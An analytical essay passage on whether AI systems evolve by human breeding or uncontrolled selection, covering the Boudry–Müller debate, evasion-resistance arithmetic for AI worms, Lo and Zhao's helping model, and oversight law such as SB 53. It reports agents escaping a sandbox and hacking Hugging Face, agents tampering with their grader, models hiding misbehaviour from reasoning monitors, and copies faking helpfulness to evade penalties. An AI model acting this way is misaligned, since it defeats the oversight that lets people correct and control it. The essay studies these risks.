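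Fierce competition does not necessarily undo this. Airlines have become safer while competing for passengers, because passengers care about safety and regulators require it. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed serious lapses in the airline's security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became one of the safest sources of energy per unit produced, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its safety.

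These comparisons are encouraging, but an AI system that deceives a third party may please the customer who pays for it without anyone else finding out, whereas a plane crash kills the airline's own customers and makes the news. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge other differences, such as the enormous range of things AI can do and how little engineers understand about how it works. They reply that breeders worked for thousands of years without understanding genes. Potato breeders sometimes produced poisonous varieties by accident, but the potatoes did not become selfish as a result.

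They also warn that a domesticated AI system may not be safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. The result of breeding depends on what the breeders want, which is reassuring only if their goals are good and they can achieve them.

### Evolvable AI

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry replied in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026 that breeding offers much less protection than this. Their abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without that control. They argue that AI research is getting dangerously close to AI systems evolving without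 human control, but do not claim that this is already happening.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes their objections and answers them at length. A magazine version, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, appeared in Quillette in May 2026. In July, PNAS published a shorter commentary by Boudry and a reply from the three researchers.

Müller and his co-authors see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards uncontrolled evolution. Boudry answers that people chose its benchmarks, and he seems to be right about this. The two sides also disagree about the exchange of traits between lineages. Boudry and Friederich argue that when companies borrow freely from one another, AI development becomes a poorer example of natural selection. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, Müller and his co-authors draw a more worrying conclusion from similar facts. Bacteria can acquire genes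 for antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria, without waiting for the right mutation. A language model could similarly work out which abilities it needs to survive, then find code that provides them. A population can therefore be a marginal example of natural selection and still adapt very quickly.

The rest of the dispute is over whether selection by many separate developers still counts as breeding, whether breeding for ability weakens control, and whether developers can see the traits they are selecting for.

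### Many breeders

Müller and his co-authors object that Boudry and Friederich assume central control. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, and many people then influence which versions spread. A company may select for docility, but a platform may then select for whatever keeps users engaged, and criminals for skill at breaking into computers.

Boudry replies that domestication has nearly always worked this way. No central authority planned medieval crops or most dog breeds; thousands of people made their own choices, often without thinking about the long-term effects. He adds that because breeders have different tastes, AI systems should be less likely to all evolve towards one selfish type. Criminals who breed an AI for hacking do harm, but they get the trait they want, much as tobacco companies did when they made cigarettes more addictive.

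He is right that this is still breeding. As long as each copy exists because somebody wanted it, people still control reproduction in the sense his definition requires. But variety among breeders helps only if the danger is that every system will become alike. If a single dangerous lineage is enough to cause the harm, more breeders mean more chances to produce one. If each of 1,000 breeders independently has a 0.1 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 63 percent. Poodle breeders could ignore what breeders of fighting dogs were doing, but the developer of a docile AI may not be able to ignore other developers if their AI can spread over the internet.

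People can also make every choice and still produce something none of them wanted. Rice farmers chose which plants to pull out, and ended up with weeds that look like rice. In the market that charged for text, Pilgrim and colleagues ended up with inaccurate agents, although nobody set out to choose them. Darwin called the milder forms of this "unconscious selection" and placed it between deliberate breeding and natural selection. Much commercial selection of AI is probably unconscious in this sense, because a company that keeps its best-selling agent may not know why it sells.

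Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't use the distinction between breeding and uncontrolled evolution unless they can measure when one has turned into the other. The share of copies that people start would be a bad measure. Suppose a million copies are running and ten of them started without anyone's permission. People control 99.999 percent of the population, but if those ten leave more than one successor each on average, an uncontrolled lineage may already be growing. A better measure would be the average number of successors that unauthorised copies leave.

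### Ability and control

The central objection in the April paper is that breeding AI for intelligence reduces the advantage that lets people control what they breed. Müller and his co-authors point out that people can control animals largely because people are more intelligent. Farmers select cows for milk and maize for plant size, which hardly affects how easy either is to control, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability.

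Boudry answers that greater ability does not bring a wish to dominate. After decades of work by programmers, the best chess computers easily beat any grandmaster, but people can switch them off as easily as ever. He thinks a drive for self-preservation would have to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of natural selection.

This is a good answer to the claim that ability always brings a desire for power, but it does not address the April paper's objection, which is about ability rather than desire. A cow that understood how gates work would be harder to keep in a field, even if it had no more desire to leave than other cows.

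Chess programs are also an easy case because they have no information about the computer they run on, the people who own it or the off switch. Improving their chess therefore gives them no means of resisting anyone. Boudry and Friederich themselves write that a chess program lacks situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what it is, how people trained it and how it affects the world. They expect companies to have strong incentives to build AI systems with this awareness, because such systems will be more powerful. We cannot predict from chess programs how those systems will behave.

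In terms of Lande and Arnold's equation, the question is whether ability and resistance to control vary together among the AI systems that developers choose from. For chess programs, they evidently do not. Nobody seems to have measured this for agents, and either answer seems plausible. Agents that follow instructions well are more useful, so selection for usefulness might make agents more obedient. But it might also favor agents that keep trying when they meet an obstacle, even if the obstacle is a safety measure.

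Another argument, which AI researchers call instrumental convergence, is that ability leads to self-preservation even without evolution. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to keep running, because it cannot achieve the goal if it is switched off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." If he is right, breeding for ability would eventually produce systems that resist being switched off, even if no breeder favoured that trait and it gave them no extra successors.

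In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry rejects this because he thinks it confuses two meanings of "goal". An animal's drives are always present and belong to a single individual that needs to survive. An AI system's goals are narrow and depend on its current task, and it does nothing unless someone asks it to. He also cites the researcher Eric Drexler, who notes that what looks like one AI is often dozens of models that start up briefly for particular jobs, with no lasting individual among them.

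One of Boudry's readers objected that this describes a chatbot better than an agent that works for days, and added that the length of the tasks agents can do has been doubling roughly every seven months. Another reader pointed to an incident in which a system running OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face. If that account is accurate, it supports Müller and his co-authors' claim that more capable systems are harder to control. But the incident does not show that the system had evolved a drive to survive, since it could have done all this just to complete its task.

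### What inspection can miss

Breeders can select only for traits they can detect. In the April paper, Müller and his co-authors argued that AI models can already deceive people, and that hidden triggers (inputs that set off unwanted behaviour) can survive ordinary safety training. In their July reply, Müller and colleagues added that developers have to judge complicated systems by their "phenotype", or outward behaviour, and that behavioural tests are likely to miss rare but catastrophic failures.

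A short calculation supports them. Suppose an AI model does something catastrophic in one conversation out of a million. A developer who tests it in 10,000 conversations has a 99 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the model then has ten million conversations a day, it will fail about ten times a day. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure. Even this assumes that the tests resemble real use, and more tests will not help if the failure depends on a trigger that nobody thinks to test. Developers could limit the damage by giving the model fewer powers, but that would make it less useful, and Müller and colleagues expect this trade-off to make the problem worse.

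Boudry concedes that developers will probably have to judge AI by its behaviour and that this is risky. But dog breeders always did the same, and they still got tame dogs. The comparison is fair for common traits but weaker for rare ones, because an unexpected bite comes from a single dog, while a hidden fault in an AI model is present in every copy.

They also disagree about whether AI models deceive people at all. Boudry argues that in biology, a deceiver gains something, and its genes become more common as a result. He thinks a language model that lies is only continuing a story in the way its training text suggests, and that the lie's success has no effect on the model's future copies. When companies find models that deceive, they retrain them, so deception should be a disadvantage.

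If users prefer flattering falsehoods and a company bases its next version on the one users like best, those falsehoods affect which traits the company keeps, so the claim that nothing depends on the lie is too strong. Retraining should reduce deception, but it can remove only what the tests reveal. Suppose that ten of 100 variants are deceptive and a test exposes eight of them. Discarding those eight lowers the deceptive share from 10 percent to about 2 percent. The two that remain can pass the test, as can their exact copies, so repeating it would not remove them. If deceptive variants also sold well, their share would rise again.

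Boudry and Friederich anticipated part of this objection, replying that an AI would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. That is true of intentional deception, but the variants in the example can deceive without intending to, as can moths that sound like toxic ones. Boudry and Friederich also argue that a properly Darwinian explanation would require selfishness to build up over many generations without any developer noticing and selecting against it. Nobody has shown that happening, and whether it could happen depends on how good the inspection is.

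Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 offers a little evidence on whether AI evolution is breeding or natural selection. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, one of the three threats it covers is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developer did not intend. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a safety classifier that affected its assessment of chemical and biological risks.

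METR published a review of the misalignment section in October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but it based this mainly on the models' still-limited abilities, not on trust in the company's safeguards or training. METR called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also suggested to METR that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed the part of Anthropic's previous report on AI that automates research and found its conclusion inadequately supported.

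### Where both sides agree

Both sides think that uncontrolled reproduction would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems competing for many generations to survive and reproduce would probably become selfish and resist being switched off. They quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined millions of robots in a walled jungle fighting for control of a robot factory, with the winners making more robots like themselves. Boudry thinks it is plausible that self-copying AI will one day escape human control, by accident or because somebody releases it on purpose.

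Animals and plants have escaped domestication many times. *Getting Back to Nature* describes how farmed and tame species have established themselves in the wild, although breeding often leaves them less able to live there. One of Boudry's readers pointed out that feral dogs keep many traits of tame ones and are still far less hostile to people than wolves. An escaped AI that people had bred to be docile might likewise stay docile for some time. But its docility could disappear if it did not help the AI's copies spread, just as parts of the genome that were not under selection disappeared in Hintze's experiments.

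If humans lost control of AI, its evolution could still have a breeder. Boudry and Friederich suggest that highly intelligent AI systems would plan their own successors instead of relying on trial and error. That would not be natural selection, but it would offer people little comfort, because the AI systems would be choosing traits for their own purposes.

The two sides also differ over how urgently to act. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. They wrote in April that AI might be approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the COVID-19 virus came from a lineage with a very long history of natural selection in animals, while people have bred AI from the start. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant that scientists already knew how new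 diseases could reach people, and that stricter rules could have made the pandemic less likely.

Boudry doubts that anyone has foreseen all the routes, and he distrusts the precautionary principle because delay can also do harm. For example, he blames opposition to genetically modified crops for keeping vitamin-enriched rice from children who then went blind. Yet he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, one of the measures the three researchers want.

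Their other main proposal goes much further than a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which could leave today's open-weight models legal. According to HUN-REN, they want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under "absolute and complete" central human control. That would rule out open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can copy it without asking.

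## How a race between AI systems and humans could unfold

Even if some AI systems escaped and began to reproduce without control, Boudry would not expect them to defeat humanity. He thinks an arms race that neither side ever wins, like the one between antibiotics and bacteria, is more likely. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry fear that attempts to control AI would select for systems that nobody can control. A third possibility is that people and AI come to benefit from each other.

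### Stalemate

Boudry considers computer viruses the closest existing thing to escaped AI. A new virus has a temporary advantage because defenders do not recognise it yet, and some viruses alter their own code to prolong that advantage. But defenders update their software long before the virus reaches every computer, and decades of computer viruses have produced no real catastrophe. Boudry expects obedient AI systems to help hunt down escaped ones in the same way. He argues that an escaped AI could win permanently only if it improved itself too fast for anyone to respond. He finds that implausible because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely kill all their prey.

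Stephenson also takes hope from nature, where even *Tyrannosaurus rex* faced parasites, food shortages and the horns of *Triceratops*. He would like to see AIs that prey on other AIs by feeding them false data, interrupting their power supplies and discouraging their investors.

People still write and revise most malware, so the history of computer viruses offers limited reassurance about AI systems. When antivirus software blocks a virus, the virus's author has to notice, work out why and write a new version. Both sides have therefore moved at roughly the speed of human programmers. A worm that runs a language model could look for another way into a system within minutes. Defenders can use language models too, but they often depend on the owners of millions of machines to install a patch, so speeding up both sides might help the attackers more.

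There are also exceptions to the rule that predators spare some of their prey. Boudry himself notes that humans drove several species of large animal to extinction towards the end of the last ice age. A predator that eats only one kind of prey goes hungry when that prey becomes rare, which gives the prey time to recover. Human hunters could live on plants and smaller animals instead, so they did not become rare along with the mammoths. They would not have needed to kill many each year either. If a herd of 10,000 can grow by at most 3 percent a year and hunters always kill 4 percent, only about 100 animals are left after 460 years. (The rates are invented.)

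Boudry replies that those animals were large and dumb, whereas escaped AIs would have to compete with tame ones. This is a good answer if the tame AIs are about as capable as the escaped ones and people can rely on them. But a balance among AI systems might not protect people. The equations for competitive exclusion show that competition can stop any one species from dominating and still eliminate some of the competitors.

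AI systems could be dangerous without being very intelligent, since even a fungus can control an ant's behavior. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* argues that any efficient self-copying system will eventually divert resources that people need to survive. This claim is too strong as a general rule, because a population confined to spare household devices might stop growing long before it took anything vital. The claim is more plausible if the systems can obtain power plants, chip factories or land.

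### Escalation

Boudry does accept one of the main warnings in the April paper by Müller and his co-authors, that imperfect containment selects for whatever evades it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Even a weak measure can do this. *Recognition–decision–execution* explains that drug doses too low to stop bacteria from growing can still favour resistant variants.

Suppose a million copies of an AI worm are running, and 1,000 of them happen to be good at hiding. Each round of clean-up removes 99 percent of the ordinary copies but only half of those that are good at hiding.

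| | Ordinary copies | Resistant copies | Total | Resistant share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the clean-up | 999,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| After one round | 9,990 | 500 | 10,490 | 4.8% |
| After two rounds | 100 | 250 | 350 | 71% |

The clean-up has removed more than 99.9 percent of the worm, but most of the 350 remaining copies are resistant. If people stop the clean-up there and both types double every 2.8 weeks, as in the earlier example of a growing population, the worm will be back to a million copies in about 32 weeks. Another round of clean-up would then leave about 360,000 copies, compared with 10,490 after the first round.

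If people instead repeated the clean-up every two weeks, each round would remove more resistant copies than had been added since the last one. Their number would fall by about 18 percent per cycle, reaching a single copy after a little more than a year. With a round every four weeks, it would grow by 36 percent per cycle and reach a million after about two years. The clean-up can therefore eradicate the worm only if people repeat it more often than the population doubles.

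Resistance can also spread only if some copies are, or become, harder to remove than others. If all million copies were identical and ordinary, three rounds would leave one copy on average, and a fourth would probably remove it. Copies that can rewrite their own code are more dangerous, because one of them might work out how to hide after the clean-up has begun. Combining removal methods should help. If one copy in 1,000 can evade each of two methods, and the two abilities are independent, only about one in a million can evade both. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once for this reason. But the abilities may not be independent, since a copy that gained full control of its machine might be able to switch off both defences.

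Evading control may also have drawbacks, just as resistance to newt poison makes snakes move less well. A copy that hides by using very little computing power does less work and probably starts fewer new copies. The resulting population could be hard to eradicate but do little damage.

### When selection would favour helping people

Stephenson also offers a more peaceful comparison, to the mites that live at the base of our eyelashes and eat dead skin. They usually do no harm, and most people do not know they exist. He suggests that people might similarly thrive on what far more powerful AIs discard. But the mites are safe because they need nothing that we want. People need electricity, land and water, which AI systems or the factories that supply them might also use.

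Samuel Butler, who imagined in 1863 that machines would rule the world, thought they might treat people kindly because they would depend on us. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) tests this idea with a mathematical model. It concludes that dependence is not enough, and that people must also give more help to the AI systems that help them than to other AI systems.

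The model follows lineages of AI copies that share weights and infrastructure. A generation lasts between three months and a year. In each generation, a copy either helps people or uses all its resources for itself. Helping takes a share c of the resources the copy could use to make new copies. Each copy inherits f, its probability of helping.

In most generations, a selfish copy leaves m successors. But with probability p, a shock such as a power failure or a fault in the shared weights hits the whole lineage, and copies then leave successors only if something restores them. The lineage can partly restore itself, which gives each copy h successors. People can add H more, which they do with probability s for a helpful copy and 1 − s for a selfish one.

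| | Average successors after a shock | Average successors in a normal generation |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful copy | sH + h | m(1 − c) |
| Selfish copy | (1 − s)H + h | m |

Because growth multiplies from one generation to the next, a single disaster can cancel many good years. A lineage that grows tenfold and then loses every copy is extinct, even though its average growth looks excellent. Selection therefore favours the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth:

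p log[(1 − s)H + h + f(2s − 1)H] + (1 − p) log[m(1 − fc)]

The simplest case is one where people never restore the wrong copies (s = 1) and the lineage cannot restore itself (h = 0). Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives

p/f = (1 − p)c/(1 − fc), so f = p/c

If shocks occur in 2 percent of generations and helping takes 10 percent of a copy's resources, the best f is 0.2. A lineage that never helped would grow fastest until the first shock destroyed it, while one that always helped would lose a tenth of its normal growth to get more protection than it needs. Selection therefore favours a limited amount of helping as insurance against shocks.

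When people make mistakes or the lineage can partly restore itself, the best value becomes

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h/H)/(2s − 1)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. With the same p and c, reducing s to 0.95 lowers f from 20 to 14.6 percent. If the lineage can also restore itself a tenth as well as people can restore it, f falls to 3.7 percent. It reaches zero when h is about 13 percent of H. Even a lineage that depends entirely on people will not evolve to help them if s is below about 86 percent.

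General goodwill does not solve this problem. If helpful AI makes humanity richer and people then support all AI systems equally, selfish lineages benefit without helping. Targeted rewards in normal times work much better. If people give helpful copies extra resources worth a share B of a copy's normal yield, and target them with the same accuracy s, selection favours always helping once (2s − 1)B is at least c. With s at 0.95 and c at 10 percent, a reward of about 11 percent is enough, however rare shocks are. Customers who pay for useful AI already provide something like this reward, but they may also pay for flattery, which lowers s.

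Selection can undo these conditions too. A lineage may do better by putting resources into its own backups than by earning help from people, and in the model it then stops helping them altogether. An AI population can also outgrow people's limited capacity to restore it. Each copy can then expect less help from people, so helping them is no longer worthwhile.

Judging which systems are helpful takes effort, but everyone may benefit from the result, so people have an incentive to leave the work to others. Lo and Zhao treat careful and careless people as two inherited types and show that the careless can take over. This seems the least realistic part of the model, because a government can pay inspectors out of taxes and change the rules within a few years.

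### Whether the help would be enough

An AI population that evolves to help people sometimes may still harm them on balance. In Lo and Zhao's model, the human population grows at the rate

g + Λ[fβ₊ − (1 − f)β₋]

Here g is the rate without AI, β₊ measures the benefit from helpful copies, β₋ measures the harm from selfish ones, and Λ rises with the number of AI copies per person. If benefit and harm are equally strong and Λ can rise without limit, people need f to be above 50 percent, so the 20 percent in the earlier example would be far too low.

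The outcome depends on whether the AI can do without people. If it needs people to restore it, a shrinking human population leaves it unable to recover from shocks. Its numbers then fall, which eases the pressure on people and, in the model, prevents human extinction. Similar dependence often stops a parasite from exterminating its host. If the AI can outgrow people without their help, it can keep growing while they decline, just as human hunter populations kept growing while the mammoths disappeared.

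Luck can also matter. Lo and Zhao simulated two histories with identical starting conditions. In one, five shocks hit the AI population during the first human generation, which slowed it down and gave people time to grow in number and become more useful to it. In the other, only one shock hit, and people eventually declined towards extinction. Of 1,000 such histories, 52 percent reached the level of help that people needed within ten human generations. Nobody has measured most of the quantities in the model, so that figure is not a forecast.

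The model also assumes that copies in a lineage choose independently whether to help. If they all made the same choice each time, mixing the two behaviours would no longer spread the risk, and selection would normally favour either always helping or never helping.

A more practical limitation is that people are unlikely to restore an escaped worm on purpose. H is therefore close to zero for such a population, and helping people gains it almost nothing. If the population spent 5 percent of its resources on helping and a selfish variant appeared, the ratio of helpful to selfish copies would fall to about 8 percent of its starting value within 50 generations. The model therefore gives more reason for hope about AI systems that still work with people than about those that have escaped.

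### People and AI as one individual

Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, propose a closer relationship, in which people and AI depend on each other so much that selection acts on them as a unit. Their precedent is the origin of complex cells, when two kinds of microbe merged. One gave rise to the nucleus and the other to the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy.

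A combination is an evolutionary individual in this sense only if it meets Lewontin's conditions as a whole. A bee colony does, because colonies produce new colonies that resemble them, but a person with a phone usually does not. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that a simple rule could change this by requiring every child to receive an AI device containing a copy of what the parents' AI had learned. Families with successful combinations would then leave more children with similar combinations.

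He supports the idea with an experiment on bacteria. Sixty small wells each started with equal numbers of red and green cells, and the green ones grew faster. Every 48 hours, half of the wells supplied cells for the next round. When the researchers chose those wells at random, green cells had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they chose the wells with the most even mixtures, both colours persisted, because selection on the pair outweighed the green cells' faster growth.

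However, the researchers enforced that selection in every round, and the cells could not move between wells on their own. A company, by contrast, can give the same AI model to millions of unrelated families and replace it many times before their children grow up. Such a model can spread even if its users have no children, like a parasite that easily infects unrelated hosts. Selection on families therefore seems unlikely to shape AI much unless a law prevents this kind of spread.

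Businesses may be better candidates than families for this kind of selection. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, suggests that a firm could store its routines, training methods and decision rules in an AI system. Someone could then copy the system to a new place, where it would recruit staff and produce a firm much like the first. Competition could favour the firms that copied themselves most reliably, and these firms would tend to keep employees who followed the AI's decisions. Selection on firms could happen much faster than selection on families.

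A merger might not be good for people. Mitochondria have lost most of their genes and work under the control of the nucleus, and Rainey warns that people could end up in a similar position. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes a possible future in which people provide energy and reproduction while AI handles information. In it, Hochberg calls such a change "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening" and notes that earlier mergers also involved a loss of autonomy but produced more complex and stable forms of life. The cell as a whole did become more complex and stable, but few people would want to be in the position of its mitochondria.

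### Penalties and central control

People can penalise harmful AI systems by giving them less computing power or making fewer copies of them. Lo and Zhao show that a harsher penalty is not always better. In one example, compliant copies give up 10 percent of their reproduction to help people. Selfish copies can avoid the penalty by giving up 15 percent to look helpful, and inspectors misjudge 10 percent of the copies that do not fake helpfulness.

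| Penalty (share of reproduction lost) | Selfish | Compliant | Faking | Selection favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | Selfish copies |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | Compliant copies |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | Faking copies |

The numbers show how many successors a copy leaves relative to an unpenalised selfish copy. A very harsh penalty favours faking because inspectors sometimes punish compliant copies by mistake. If they made this mistake 2 percent of the time instead of 10, compliance would win at any penalty above about 10 percent, as long as faking did not become easier.

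Something like the problem in this example has already occurred. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which AI models lost reward when their written reasoning showed misbehaviour. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping. In a 2026 OpenAI evaluation, much of the activity of about 1,200 agents went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Neither case involved selection among self-copying systems, but both show that evasion can arise without many generations of evolution.

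Müller and his co-authors want central control of AI reproduction to be complete because partial control favours systems that escape it. Partial control does favour these systems, but a population can still die out if even its most evasive members leave fewer than one successor each on average. Smallpox disappeared although vaccination never reached everyone. The goal could therefore be to keep that average below one, which is difficult but more realistic than preventing every unauthorised copy.

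### Registration, thresholds and law

A less drastic proposal, in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), would let agents copy themselves under supervision. Every copy would need an entry in a register at the moment it starts. Software that relays agents' actions would block those of unregistered copies, and limits on the parent agent's spending would restrict how much computing power its copies could use. The agent's owner could be liable for unregistered copies. This could work well for agents that rent their machines and make payments through supervised channels. It would do much less against a worm on stolen machines, although registered agents would have to report any unregistered ones they encountered.

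Rana and Singh want regulators to check whether a system could become an evolving lineage before it does. Their assessment covers five properties:

- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances
- whether its instructions, memories, tools or code persist in later versions
- whether it can vary, for example by rewriting or fine-tuning itself
- whether rewards, sales, survival or successful evasion favour some variants
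- whether it can reach things like cloud computers, robots or a company's internal processes

The first four largely restate Lewontin's conditions, and the fifth covers access to the resources that copies need. Developers of high-impact agents would also have to record the descent of instructions, memories and modified models. This would make it easier to trace a dangerous trait to its source and find the other systems that inherited it.

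Rana and Singh call for explicit thresholds before release, but most of their examples are bans or technical requirements. The rules would bar agents from obtaining cloud computing on their own or deploying themselves unsupervised, and would require developers to be able to revoke each variant and to test that it can be shut down. These rules are clear enough to enforce, but they set no limit on variation or copying. They would also constrain law-abiding developers but not criminals who modify an open-weight model.

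Rana and Singh find that many current frameworks focus on a model's abilities, intended use, security and human oversight. These matter, but assessing them does not show when a single system has become a population whose members vary and compete.

California's SB 53 illustrates the gap. The law, which was signed on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025), requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and share their assessments of catastrophic risk. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user, but only if a single incident could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A population of AI systems that spread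 quietly might not meet that definition until it was large.

The law also requires developers to report certain incidents. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists loss of control that causes injury or major property damage, and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A population that doubled every three days would grow 32-fold in those 15 days. These duties apply to the developers of the most advanced models, so they probably wouldn't cover a worm that someone else built from a small open-weight model.
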